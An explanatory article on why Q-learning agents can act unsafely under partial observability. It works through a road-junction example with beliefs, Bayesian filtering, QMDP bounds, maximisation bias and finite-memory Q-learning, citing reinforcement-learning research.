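# Safety of Q-learning agents under partial observability and belief uncertainty

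## Hidden states, beliefs and Q-values

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. In Q-learning, introduced by Christopher Watkins in 1989, the agent estimates the total future reward that would follow each action and takes the action with the highest estimate. This can be unsafe when the agent cannot observe everything that matters. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of switching on a light, which is useful and harmless in most situations but dangerous during a gas leak. An agent that cannot detect gas will correctly learn that switching on the light brings reward on average.

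A car waiting to cross a road is in the same position when a parked lorry hides whether the road is clear or another car is coming. *Belief State Planning for Autonomously Navigating Urban Intersections* (Bouton, Cosgun and Kochenderfer, 2017) reports that 40 per cent of driving accidents happen at intersections, and it treats crossing a junction without signals as a problem of acting on incomplete observations. A simplified version with two states and three actions can be solved by hand.

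### States, actions, rewards and Q-learning

The usual model for a sequence of decisions is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Reinforcement Learning*, a 1996 survey of the field by Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, defines an MDP as a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function R(s, a) that gives the expected immediate reward for action a in state s, and a transition function T(s, a, s′) that gives the probability of moving from state s to state s′ after action a. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The agent looks for the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards, where a reward t steps ahead is usually multiplied by γ^t, for a discount factor γ between 0 and 1.

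The optimal Q-value Q\*(s, a) is the expected total from taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. It satisfies

Q\*(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ T(s, a, s′) max_a′ Q\*(s′, a′).

An agent that had these numbers would need no further planning, since the best action in any state is the one with the largest Q\*. An agent that does not know T and R cannot compute the sum, and Q-learning puts experience in its place. After each step the agent has a state s, an action a, a reward r and a next state s′, and with these it revises one entry of its table:

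Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max_a′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ].

The bracketed term is the gap between a fresh estimate and the old one, and the learning rate α sets how much of that gap the agent closes. If the entry for crossing the road is 10, α is 0.1, and a crossing ends the episode with a collision and a reward of −100, the new entry is 10 + 0.1 × (−100 − 10) = −1.

The table converges to Q\* with probability 1 if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often and α shrinks at a suitable rate. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore add that the method also works without discounting if the optimal policy is guaranteed to reach an end state that gives no further reward and the problem restarts from time to time. A single crossing meets that condition. The requirement to try every action infinitely often is harder to accept because it includes driving into traffic, but an agent that doesn't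 meet it can end up with distorted Q-values.

A deep Q-network replaces the table with a neural network that takes in a description of the situation and outputs one Q-value per action. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained such networks on video games. Training moves the network's outputs towards the same target as before, using past transitions drawn at random from a memory. The 2015 version, described in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), computes the target with a periodically updated copy of the network.

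### When part of the state is hidden

So far we have assumed that the agent observes the full state s, but in the Atari games it did not quite do so. Mnih and colleagues point out that many different game states produce the same screen, and they gave the network the last four frames instead of one. Four frames are enough to show which way a ball is moving, but if a lorry always blocks the camera's view of a car, adding more frames won't reveal the car.

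A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is an MDP in which the agent may not observe the full state. The version in *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) adds an initial distribution over states, a set of observations, and the probability O(z | s) of observing z in state s. States still change according to T and rewards still depend on the true state, but the agent receives only z. The hidden state is the part of the true state that z leaves out.

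One could ignore partial observability and run Q-learning on observations as if they were states. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore describe an agent trying to get from an office to a printer, which often ends up in one of two places that both look like "hall" but require opposite moves. Any fixed rule that maps observations to moves takes infinitely many steps on average to reach the printer, because it always gives the wrong move in one of the two halls. Q-learning also loses its convergence guarantee in this setting. It handles small departures from the Markov property well, but its estimates oscillate in some simple environments.

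An agent can compensate for hidden states by using memory. A compact form of memory is a belief, which is a probability distribution over the states the agent might be in, given what it has seen and done. *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* (2023) writes it as b_t(s) = Pr(s_t = s | h_t), where h_t is the history of actions and observations up to time t. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) explains that a correctly computed belief is a sufficient statistic, so no further detail about the past could raise the agent's expected reward.

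The procedure that keeps the belief up to date is the filter, or state estimator. Given an old belief b, an action a and an observation z, Bayes' rule gives

b′(s′) = Pr(z | s′, a) Σ_s T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(z | a, b).

The sum carries the old belief forward through the transition probabilities. The factor in front reweights each state by how likely the observation was in that state, and the denominator makes the results add up to 1.

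At the junction, let the probability that a car is coming start at 0.04, and give the waiting car a sensor that listens for engines. The sensor misses an approaching car 12 per cent of the time and raises a false alarm on an empty road 0.5 per cent of the time. (These figures are invented for the arithmetic.) It now registers nothing. Listening does not change whether a car is coming, so the sum leaves the belief as it was and only the reweighting matters:

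- coming: 0.12 × 0.04 = 0.0048
- clear: 0.995 × 0.96 = 0.9552

The two add up to 0.96, and the new probability that a car is coming is 0.0048 / 0.96 = 0.005.

The sensor's silence makes a hidden car eight times less likely but does not rule one out. The belief support, the set of states with probability above zero, is {clear, coming} both before and after the update. Only a sensor that never missed a car could have removed "coming". Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra give another small example, a corridor of four squares where moves go the wrong way one time in ten and only the goal square looks different. The agent is equally likely to start in any of the other three. After two moves east without sight of the goal, their probabilities are 0.100, 0.164 and 0.736, and all three squares stay in the support until the agent sees the goal.

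Belief supports are useful partly because they are less detailed than beliefs. A problem with n states has infinitely many possible beliefs but at most 2^n − 1 supports. Updating a support also requires knowing only which transitions and observations are possible, whereas the full Bayesian update requires knowing all their probabilities, which Carr, Junges and colleagues call a strong assumption.

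### The value of going, yielding and looking

Let p be the probability that a car is coming. The waiting car has three actions:

- Go pays 10 if the road is clear and −100 if a car is coming.
- Yield means waiting until any traffic must have passed. It pays 4 in both states.
- Look costs 1 and reveals the state, after which the best action follows.

There is no discounting. Because the agent cannot condition on the state, it has to value actions at a belief b, where the immediate reward of an action is the average Σ_s b(s) R(s, a). For going, this is 10(1 − p) − 100p = 10 − 110p. Yielding is worth 4 for any p. Looking takes one more step. The agent receives −1 for looking, then either finds the road clear with probability 1 − p and goes for a reward of 10, or finds a car with probability p and yields for a reward of 4. The expected total is −1 + 10(1 − p) + 4p = 9 − 6p.

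| Probability that a car is coming | Go | Yield | Look |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 9.45 | 4 | 8.97 |
| 0.04 | 5.60 | 4 | 8.76 |
| 0.5 | −45 | 4 | 6 |

Before the sensor reading, at p = 0.04, the best action was to look. After it, at p = 0.005, the best action is to go, because p has fallen below the threshold of 1/104, a little under 1 per cent. The value-maximising agent therefore drives out with a collision risk of one in 200, although its belief support contains the state in which driving out means a collision. The Q-values are exact, and the action is optimal under the given rewards.

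Looking reduces the agent's reward by 1, so it is worthwhile only when the information adds more than that. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra connect this trade-off with the value of information. The benefit of looking shrinks as the agent becomes more confident. If looking were free, the agent's expected value would be 10 − 6p. At p = 0.04, this is 9.76, compared with 5.60 for going without looking, so the information is worth 4.16 and the agent should look. At p = 0.005, the values are 9.97 and 9.45, so the information is worth only 0.52 and the agent should not look.

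The payoffs of 10, −100 and −1 come from a well-known puzzle in the same paper. An agent faces two doors, one with a reward behind it (10) and one with a tiger (−100). It can also listen, at −1 each time, which identifies the tiger's door correctly 85 per cent of the time. With a single decision left, the optimal agent opens a door if it is at least 90 per cent sure which one is safe. With an unlimited future, it listens until it has heard the tiger twice more on one side than on the other. By Bayes' rule, that still leaves a 3 per cent chance of opening the wrong door (0.15² against 0.85²). When listening is only 65 per cent reliable, the required lead rises to five, and the same calculation gives 4.3 per cent. The optimal agent with worse hearing listens for longer and still accepts more risk, because reaching any given level of certainty takes more listening.

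All these values depend on an accurate belief. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra acknowledge that averaging rewards over a belief may look strange, as if the agent earned reward "for merely believing that it is in good states". They answer that a filter built from a correct model gives the true probabilities, so the average is the true expected reward. That seems right, but it depends heavily on the model being correct. If the engine sensor misses 30 per cent of approaching cars but the filter's model uses 12 per cent, the filter gives p = 0.005 when the correct figure is about 0.0124. At the correct figure, going is worth 8.64 and looking 8.93, so the agent goes when it should look, and its risk of collision is about two and a half times what it has computed.

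Carr, Junges and colleagues note that finding an optimal policy for a POMDP over an unlimited horizon is undecidable in general, even when the full model is known. In practice, agents use approximations.

### Three meanings of "safe"

Is it safe to go at p = 0.005? People who disagree about this may simply be using the word differently.

Under the loosest definition, an action is safe if it does no harm in the most likely state. Going then counts as safe whenever p is below one half, even at p = 0.49, where its expected value is −43.9. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra consider choosing actions based on the most probable state and conclude that this works in some cases but is insufficient in general, because an agent must also take account of how unsure it is. The test seems almost useless for safety, because the states that matter most are often unlikely.

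Under a second reading, an action must be safe with high probability, meaning that the collision risk stays below some limit. With a limit of 1 per cent, going is acceptable at p = 0.005 but not at p = 0.04. The limit means little unless it is specified for one action, one step or a whole trajectory. Any error in the belief also affects the computed risk. With the faulty sensor model above, the agent computes a risk of 0.5 per cent and accepts the action, although the actual risk of 1.24 per cent is over the limit.

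The strictest reading of "safe" is safe in every possible state. Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu use this reading, which requires the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state, one the agent must not enter, to be exactly zero. Going fails for every p above zero. Yielding passes, and so does looking if the look itself exposes the car to no danger. Safety depends only on which states are in the belief support, so the misjudged sensor does no harm here, but a filter that wrongly removed "coming" from the support would do a great deal of harm.

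How much reward a strict agent gives up depends on whether it has a safe way to learn more. At p = 0.005, the strict agent looks and gives up 0.48 in expected reward. Without the option to look, it can only yield, which earns 4 instead of 9.45. *Safe Occlusion-aware Autonomous Driving via Game-Theoretic Active Perception* (2021) reports a sharper case from a T-junction where parked trucks hid part of the oncoming lane. A baseline planner that allowed for every place a hidden car might reach, but ignored what later measurements would rule out, always froze before the junction. The planner that accounted for those measurements was able to cross. Agents can also learn similar behavior through training. In *Navigating Occluded Intersections with Autonomous Vehicles using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017), agents at a junction with a blocked view discovered exploratory actions such as creeping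 forward to see past the obstacle.

Giving a learning agent its belief support, the list of states it might be in, does not guarantee strict safety. Carr, Junges and colleagues gave agents this list as an extra input, but without a further restriction on their actions, the agents still made unsafe choices, sometimes even after training. An agent can have "coming" on its list and still assign the highest Q-value to going.

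## Why the highest-valued action can be unsafe

At p = 0.005, the waiting car drives out even with exact Q-values and a correct belief. Most agents have neither, because they learn their Q-values from a limited number of crossings and often keep no belief at all. For these agents, driving out can get the highest value in several more ways.

### Raising the penalty for a collision

Even with exact values, the agent goes whenever p is below 1/104 (about 0.0096). Making the collision penalty harsher than −100 lowers this threshold but does not eliminate it. With a collision reward of −C, going has an expected value of 10 − (10 + C)p and looking has 9 − 6p, so the agent prefers to go when p is below 1/(C + 4). If the car has no way to look, the agent chooses between going and yielding, and it goes when p is below 6/(C + 10).

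| Collision reward | Goes instead of looking if p is below | Goes instead of yielding if p is below |
|---|---|---|
| −100 | 0.0096 | 0.0545 |
| −200 | 0.0049 | 0.0286 |
| −1,000 | 0.0010 | 0.0059 |
| −10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0006 |

Doubling the penalty makes the agent look instead of go at p = 0.005, where looking is now worth 8.97 and going 8.95. At p = 0.004 the agent still goes. With any finite penalty, it will still go when p is above zero but small enough.

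Choosing the collision penalty C does not by itself set the limit on risk, because the limit also depends on every other reward. With a collision penalty of 100, the agent accepts a risk of just under 1 per cent where it can look and over 5 per cent where it can't. If the penalty for looking were 2 instead of 1, the limit where it can look would double. The collision penalty determines how much time the agent will give up to avoid a collision, and the resulting risk varies from one junction to the next. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Zaccaria, Jordan and colleagues, 2026) also starts from the premise that maximising reward alone does not ensure safe behaviour, and it sets a separate limit on the cost of unsafe events.

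An infinite penalty would rule out going at any p above zero, but Q-learning can't average infinite rewards. The entry for going would stay at 10 until the first collision, then drop to minus infinity and stay there.

### Different states, one Q-value

Many Q-learning agents don't maintain a belief about the hidden state and index their Q-values by observation instead. The view of the parked lorry is then a single observation X, and the agent uses the same Q-value for going whether the road is clear or a car is approaching.

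Each visit changes the entry by α [ r + γ max_a′ Q(X′, a′) − Q(X, a) ]. The reward r and the next observation X′ depend on the hidden state, so the bracket differs from visit to visit even when the agent sees and does the same thing. The entry can settle only where the bracket averages zero over all visits:

Q(X, a) = Σ_s P^π(s | X, a) [ R(s, a) + γ Σ_X′ P(X′ | s, a) max_a′ Q(X′, a′) ].

Here P^π(s | X, a) is the share of times the hidden state was s, out of all the times the agent saw X and took action a while following its training policy π. Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan proved in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (1994) that Q-learning converges to this solution if the agent follows one fixed policy during training and that policy keeps trying every action. They also assume suitable learning rates and an environment whose states keep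 recurring under any policy.

Going ends the episode, so its Q-table entry is 10 − 110f, where f is the share of training departures on which a car was coming. If f is 0.04, the entry is 5.60, which is also the expected value of going when the agent believes there is a 0.04 probability that a car is coming. But f depends on how the agent behaved in training, while its belief depends on what it has just seen and done. In a fully observed problem, the training policy doesn't affect the values that Q-learning converges to, as long as the policy keeps trying every action in every state. Singh and colleagues point out that no algorithm for POMDPs can keep this advantage.

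Suppose the car drives down a street of identical junctions, each with a parked lorry and no room to look. If it yields, it reaches the next junction after traffic has thinned, and p is 0.01. If it goes without waiting, it arrives in heavy traffic, and p is 0.2. The agent sees the same view in both cases and counts only the reward at the current junction. The true value of going is 8.9 in thin traffic and −12 in heavy traffic, while yielding is always worth 4.

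If this agent is trained with a policy that goes at one junction in ten, chosen at random, then f is 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.029, and the entry for going converges to 6.81. The trained agent then goes at every junction, so it always arrives in thick traffic, where it has a one in five chance of a collision at each junction. The convergence theorem also covers an agent trained with a policy that goes half the time, but in that case f is 0.105 and the entry converges to −1.55, so the agent always yields.

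The theorem no longer applies if the agent follows its own changing Q-values during training. Suppose it takes the higher-valued action at 19 of every 20 junctions and the other action at the remaining one. While going has the higher value, f is about 0.19 and the entry for going falls towards −11. Once the entry drops below 4, the agent mostly yields, f shrinks to about 0.02, and the entry rises towards 7.9 until the agent starts going again. A smaller learning rate shrinks the swings, but the agent keeps switching between mostly going and mostly yielding. This is one way to produce the oscillation that Kaelbling and colleagues warn about.

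The maximum inside the update causes a different failure. Take a single junction where the car arrives at p = 0.2 and can either go or wait. Waiting gives a reward of −1 and lowers p to 0.01. The right plan is to wait once and then go, for a total of −1 + 8.9 = 7.9. But the agent still sees X after waiting, so the value of waiting is −1 plus the highest value at X. Waiting is therefore valued at exactly 1 less than going, for any training mix, and the agent goes without waiting. Singh and colleagues attribute such errors to the assumption, built into the update, that one step is enough to show what an action leads to. *Learning Policies with External Memory* reports that methods oriented more towards total reward, such as sarsa(λ), often do very well where Q-learning does poorly.

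An agent that sees only X cannot learn to wait exactly once, whichever update rule it uses, because it has no record of having waited. It can randomise, but if it goes with probability 0.22 at each step, which is about the best choice, its expected reward is 0.76, far short of 7.9, and it still has a 5 per cent chance of a collision.

Singh and colleagues show how badly such confusion can hurt performance, using a problem with two states that look alike, where the rewarding action in one is the losing action in the other. The right action gives a reward of R and moves the agent to the other state, and the wrong one gives −R. With R = 1 and γ = 0.9, an agent that sees the state earns 10 in total. The best fixed choice of action earns −8, and choosing at random earns 0. The gap grows without limit as R grows. They conclude that performance can't be expected to degrade gracefully in general,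 which seems to conflict with the view of Kaelbling and colleagues that Q-learning copes well with small breaches of the Markov property. Perhaps both are right about different problems. For safety, the 1994 example from Singh and colleagues seems the better guide, since only two states look alike at the junction too.

*Convergence of regularized agent-state-based Q-learning in POMDPs* (Sinha, Geist and Mahajan, 2025) extends the convergence result to the kinds of agent that people build. It covers any agent that updates a summary of its past step by step, such as the last few frames or the internal state of a neural network. The learned values converge, and the limit again depends on the long-run mix of hidden states under the training policy. The method also adds a term to the objective that can make the final policy random, for example by choosing each action with probability proportional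 to exp(βQ). Sinha, Geist and Mahajan count this as an advantage because random policies can outperform deterministic ones under partial observability. But at the junction, with β = 1 and the values at p = 0.04 (5.60 for going, 4 for yielding, 8.76 for looking), the car goes about 4 per cent of the time although looking is clearly best. *Adaptive Agent Design* (2026) proves convergence for a similar method and lets the designer vary the summary itself, which also changes the limit.

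Convergence guarantees are weaker for agents that do not store Q-values in a table. *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation for Non-Markov Processes* (Kara, 2026) studies Q-values computed as a weighted sum of features. With these Q-values, Q-learning generally fails to converge, as it can even in fully observed problems. One exception is when the features only sort situations into bins, which makes the method equivalent to using a table. The guarantees do not cover deep Q-networks.

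### Training in light traffic, driving in heavy traffic

A Q-value averages over the mix of situations seen in training, so it becomes inaccurate when that mix changes. An agent trained at p = 0.005 learns Q-values of 9.45 for going and 8.97 for looking, so it goes. At a busier junction where p is 0.1, it still goes, although going is now worth −1 and looking 8.4. It scores 9.4 points less per crossing, on average, than it would by looking, and it collides one time in ten.

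The opposite mistake does little harm. An agent trained at p = 0.1 and moved to the quiet junction keeps looking when it could go, and loses 0.48 in value per crossing. This suggests that it is sensible to train on more danger than the agent will meet, but adding some busy junctions to the training set may not be enough. If 97 per cent of training crossings are quiet and 3 per cent busy, and the two look alike, f is 0.00785. Going is then worth 9.14 on average and looking 8.95, so the agent goes at both kinds of junction. If 5 per cent of crossings are busy, looking is worth 0.014 more than going.

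*Navigating Occluded Intersections with Autonomous Vehicles using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by David Isele and colleagues, reports measurements of this kind from simulated junctions with a clear view. They trained deep Q-networks on one manoeuvre each and tested them on others without further training. A network trained on right turns scored 99.0 per cent on right turns, 70.1 per cent on left turns across two lanes, and 58.7 per cent on a busy six-lane crossing. A network trained on the left turns scored 91.7 per cent on them. No network transferred well to every task. The roads differed as well as the traffic, so the drop can't be attributed to the frequency of danger alone.

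### Picking the best of several noisy estimates

So far we have assumed that each Q-value is a true average over some mix of states. A learned Q-value also contains random error, and taking the maximum tends to select actions whose values are overestimated.

In the busy junction example, with p = 0.1 and no chance to look, yielding is worth 4. The car can drive out at any of four speeds, which all carry the same risk and are worth −1. The agent has tried each speed ten times, and each entry is the average of the rewards it received. The probability of ten tries at one speed without a collision is 0.9^10 = 0.35, and the entry is then 10. The probability that at least one of the four speeds has no collisions is 1 − 0.65^4 = 0.82. Each entry is correct on average, but the largest of the four averages about 8. In 82 per cent of cases, the agent drives out at a speed with no recorded collisions,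 because that entry of 10 exceeds the value of yielding.

This is maximisation bias. It also inflates the value of the approach road to the junction, because the Q-learning target uses the same maximum to value the next state. More trials shrink the bias, and further training tends to correct an overestimated action because the agent keeps choosing it, but outside a simulator this correction requires a real collision.

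A harsher penalty makes the estimates noisier. With a collision reward of −10,000 and a collision probability of p = 0.001, the expected value of going is about zero and the agent should yield. But after going a thousand times, the agent still has a 37 per cent chance of never having had a collision.

Double Q-learning, which Hado van Hasselt introduced in 2010, reduces the bias with two tables, A and B, trained on separate experience. To value the next state, one table picks the action and the other supplies its value:

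r + γ Q_B(s′, argmax_a′ Q_A(s′, a′)).

A lucky run in table A has no effect on table B, so B's value for the chosen speed averages −1. If yielding is also an option and both tables value it correctly at 4, ordinary Q-learning values the junction at 0.82 × 10 + 0.18 × 4 = 8.92 on average. The double estimate averages 0.82 × (−1) + 0.18 × 4 = −0.10. The true value is 4, so the double estimate is too low. It correctly measures the value of following table A, but that would usually mean driving out instead of yielding.

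A second table therefore doesn't solve the problem at the junction. If the agent averages the two tables before acting, the estimate for each speed is based on twenty tries, and any speed with no more than one collision gets a higher estimated value than yielding. At least one of the four speeds will have that few collisions 86 per cent of the time. A second table also doesn't correct an error that both tables share. If all the training took place in light traffic, both tables will give going a value of about 9.45.

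### What memory can repair

The simplest form of memory is a window of recent observations and actions. The agent treats this window as if it were the state, much as the Atari networks did with their last four frames.

In the earlier engine sensor example, p is 0.04 before the reading. An agent that forgets the reading has a single entry for going, worth 5.60, while an agent that remembers the reading has two. After silence, p is 0.005 and going is worth 9.45. After an alarm, p is 0.88 and going is worth −86.8. Silence occurs 96 per cent of the time, so the weighted average of the two values is 5.60.

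Better memory raised the agent's reward but also its collision risk. The agent without memory always looks, for a reward of 8.76, and never collides. The agent with memory goes after silence and yields after an alarm. Its average reward is 9.23, but it collides in 0.48 per cent of crossings.

A window cuts off anything older than its length, but a recurrent neural network carries an internal state from step to step and can in principle retain a clue for as long as it is useful. Hausknecht and Stone (2015), in *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs*, found that adding such a network to deep Q-learning brought the learned values closer to those of an agent that sees the full state. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2017), in *On Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning for POMDPs*, also gave the network the agent's past actions. Past actions matter at a junction, where a blocked view means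 something different after creeping forward than after standing still. Kaelbling and colleagues had already noted in their 1996 survey that recurrent Q-learning seemed to work on simple problems but could get stuck in poor solutions on harder ones.

For windows there is a proper guarantee. Kara and Yüksel (2021), in *Convergence of Finite Memory Q-Learning for POMDPs and Near Optimality*, show that Q-learning on windows converges under three conditions:

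- the learning rate for each entry is one over the number of visits to it
- the hidden state settles into a unique long-run distribution, π\*, under the exploration policy
- the agent visits every combination of window and action infinitely often

The limit is the exact solution of a slightly wrong problem. In that problem, the belief at the start of every window is π\*, whatever really happened earlier. With N steps in the window, the resulting policy loses at most

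2‖c‖ / (1 − β) × Σ_t β^t L_t

in expected total cost, where ‖c‖ is the largest possible cost of one step and β is the discount factor. L_t measures how far apart two beliefs still are after N steps of the same observations and actions, if one started from the true belief and the other from π\*.

The guarantee is useful only if this distance shrinks as the window grows, a property called filter stability. For example, if two filters start at p = 0.2 and p = 0.04, one silent reading moves them to 0.029 and 0.005, reducing the gap from 0.16 to 0.024. *Model-Based Learning of Near-Optimal Finite-Window Policies in POMDPs* (2026) calls guarantees for finite windows seemingly hopeless without this property, because the decisive information could lie arbitrarily far in the past.

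A filter does not automatically forget its starting belief. If the two filters start at 0.04 and 0.005 and the sensor sounds an alarm, they jump to 0.88 and 0.47, and the gap between them grows from 0.035 to 0.41. A reliable signal can thus drive apart two beliefs that were almost the same, which is why *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* (2026) requires observations to be sufficiently noisy and states to change at random quickly enough. Kara and Yüksel describe another way to get forgetting, in which observations are informative enough for the filter to find the true state from any starting point, but proofs of that kind often give no rate of convergence.

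Even if all the conditions hold, the learned policy can be unsafe. The bound concerns only expected cost, and the optimal policy itself drives out at p = 0.005. The bound is also loose. With a largest cost of 100, β = 0.9 and beliefs that differ by only 0.005 (L_t = 0.01 in the paper's units), it permits a loss of 200, twice the collision penalty. Even a far tighter bound would leave room for accidents. A collision costs 110 more than a clear crossing, so a policy within 1.1 points of the optimum could collide in an extra 1 per cent of crossings.

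Zaccaria and colleagues address part of this problem by setting a separate limit on expected cost. They show that a policy that meets the limit in the windowed model can exceed it in the real environment by up to 2(1 − κ)^l / (1 − γ)², where l is the window length and κ is the fraction by which the gap between two beliefs shrinks at every step. They therefore subtract this error from the limit before training. The window must be long for this error to be small. With κ = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the error first falls below 0.01 at l = 15. With two possible observations and three actions, there are about 940 billion different windows of that length, far too many for tabular Q-learning, which must visit each one repeatedly. *Finite-Time Convergence and Regret Guarantees for Neural Reinforcement Learning in POMDPs* (2026) extends the finite-memory approach to neural networks, which do not need an entry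 for every window.

### Collision rates at junctions with a blocked view

Isele and colleagues also tested deep Q-networks on a left turn across two lanes with objects blocking the view. The networks received a grid map of the surroundings with hidden cells marked. One network could only choose when to go, another could also creep forward, and a third controlled its speed throughout. The researchers compared them with a hand-written rule that creeps forward and goes only when every visible car is far enough away in time. They had tuned the rule's safety margin to the lowest value that gave no collisions. The collision rates, in per cent, were as follows:

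| Length of obstruction | Hand-written rule, with creeping | Network: wait or go | Network: wait, creep or go | Network: full speed control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 0.0 | 29.2 | 7.1 | 7.3 |
| 60 m | 0.0 | 36.65 | 7.1 | 11.05 |
| 90 m | 0.0 | 27.9 | 3.7 | 13.8 |

On four ordinary junctions with a clear view, the wait-or-go network collided only 7 times in 40,000 runs. It collided far more often when its view was blocked, partly because the researchers also doubled the traffic and stopped other cars from braking in those tests, which made any misjudged departure more likely to end in a crash. But under these same conditions, letting the network creep forward cut collisions from 29.2 to 7.1 per cent at 30 metres, which is strong evidence that much of the danger came from cars it could not see.

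The rewards partly explain why the creeping network still collided when a safe rule was available. The paper lists +1 for a successful crossing, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for each step of a fifth of a second. The following estimates assume that these rewards also applied in the blocked tests, and they ignore discounting. At 30 metres the hand-written rule took 28.6 seconds per successful crossing and ran out of time in about 16 per cent of runs, so its average score is roughly −0.8. The creeping network took 11.7 seconds and averages roughly −0.4, collisions included. It therefore did better than the rule on the measure that Q-learning maximises, even though it crashed in one run out of fourteen.

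A collision penalty above about 17 would reverse that ranking, but it would also change what the network learns. Isele and colleagues say that shaping rewards to reach zero collisions is known to be difficult.

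## Averaging Q-values over a belief

Isele and colleagues trained their networks on what the car could observe. A simulator also records where the hidden cars are, so an agent can learn its Q-values from the full state and account for its uncertainty later, when it is driving. The simplest method of this kind is QMDP, which averages these fully observed Q-values over the agent's belief about the state. It goes back to *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments* by Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling (1995).

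### How QMDP works

1. In training, the agent runs Q-learning as if it could always see the state. This gives a table Q_MDP(s, a).
2. On the road, a filter keeps a belief b over the hidden states.
3. For each action, the agent averages the table over the belief: Q(b, a) = Σ_s b(s) Q_MDP(s, a).
4. It takes the action with the largest average, receives an observation, updates the belief and returns to step 3.

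At the junction, Q_MDP has only six entries:

| Hidden state | Go | Yield | Look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 10 | 4 | 9 |
| Coming | −100 | 4 | 3 |

At p = 0.04, the averages are 5.60 for going, 4 for yielding and 8.76 for looking, the same as the exact values given earlier. QMDP makes no error here because going and yielding end the episode, and looking reveals the state.

An agent that could see the state would never look, because looking is worth 1 less than the best action in both rows. The QMDP agent does look, because looking is always close in value to the best action, while going is sometimes disastrous. Littman and colleagues had pointed out that in some problems a QMDP agent never chooses an action that gathers information. Hauskrecht (2011), in *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, first published in 2000, replies that this is not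 true in general, and the junction example supports him. But the agent's choice doesn't depend on the information it would gain, so it would still look if the camera were switched off.

### Why QMDP never underestimates

The QMDP value of an action is always at least as high as its true optimal value. Hauskrecht's proof swaps a maximum and a sum, and it can be done by induction on the number of decisions.

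1. With one decision left, both values are the average immediate reward Σ_s b(s) R(s, a), so they are equal.
2. A partially sighted agent must pick one action for all the states it might be in. An agent that sees the state can pick a different action in each. The largest average is therefore at most the average of the largest values: max_a Σ_s b(s) Q(s, a) ≤ Σ_s b(s) max_a Q(s, a).
3. With two decisions left, the true value of an action is R(b, a) + γ Σ_z Pr(z | b, a) V(b_z), where b_z is the belief after observing z and V(b_z) is the best value available there. By step 2, V(b_z) is at most Σ_s′ b_z(s′) V_MDP(s′), where V_MDP(s′) is the best fully observed value in state s′.
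4. Observations move the belief up or down, but on average they leave it where the transition probabilities put it: Σ_z Pr(z | b, a) b_z(s′) = Σ_s b(s) T(s, a, s′). Substituting this into step 3 gives an upper limit of Σ_s b(s) [ R(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ T(s, a, s′) V_MDP(s′) ], which is the QMDP value.
5. The same argument takes us from two decisions to three, and so on. With discounting, it also holds in the limit of an unlimited future.

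The observation probabilities drop out in step 4, so the QMDP formula doesn't contain them. QMDP values every action as if the state would become visible immediately afterward, an assumption that *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* (2014) describes as all partial observability disappearing after a single step. An action gets no extra value for providing information, because QMDP assumes that the same information follows every action. At p = 0.1, QMDP assigns looking a value of 8.4 whether or not the camera works. With a broken camera, the true value is 3, because the car loses 1 by looking and then can do no better than yield.

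Because QMDP gives an upper bound, its errors make actions look better than they are, which is a problem for safety. The error also varies between actions. QMDP gives the exact value of an action that settles the matter at once, such as going, but can overvalue any action that delays the decision.

### Creeping without seeing

Suppose the car has a fourth action, creep, which gives a reward of 0 and moves the car forward, but the lorry still blocks the view. The car must then either go or reverse. If the road is clear, a van will have moved up behind the car, so going gives 10 and reversing into the van gives −100. If another car is coming, going causes a collision and gives −100, while reversing gives 3.

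If the car could see the state after creeping, it would go when the road was clear and reverse when it wasn't. Q_MDP for creeping is therefore 10 in the clear state and 3 in the other. At p = 0.1 the averages are:

- creep: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 3 = 9.3
- look: 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 3 = 8.4
- yield: 4
- go: 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1

The QMDP agent creeps but learns nothing, so p is still 0.1. Going is then worth −1 and reversing is worth 0.9 × (−100) + 0.1 × 3 = −89.7, so the agent goes, with a 10 per cent risk of a collision. The true value of creeping was −1. The agent's estimate drops from 9.3 to −1 in one step, although nothing unexpected has happened.

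QMDP makes the same mistake at other values of p besides 0.1. It assigns creeping a value of 10 − 7p and looking a value of 9 − 6p, so it ranks creeping above looking for every p below 1, and it chooses creeping over yielding until p exceeds 6/7. At p = 0.5, creeping gets 6.5 and looking gets 6, so the car creeps, then goes, and collides half the time. The mistake is harmless when p is very small. At p = 0.005, the car creeps and then goes, which has the same value and risk as going at once.

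A larger collision penalty doesn't help the agent avoid the trap. In the exact calculation, it lowered the risk the agent would accept. Averaging Q-values leaves the value of creeping at 9.3 even with a penalty of a million, because the Q-values are computed as if the agent will see the state after creeping, and an agent that sees the state never collides. The penalty only affects the calculation once the car has crept forward and has no good option left.

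### Revealing the state one step late

Hauskrecht proposed the fast informed bound to take some account of what the agent cannot see. It also stores one value per state and action, but computes it differently:

Q_FIB(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ_z max_a′ Σ_s′ Pr(s′, z | s, a) Q_FIB(s′, a′).

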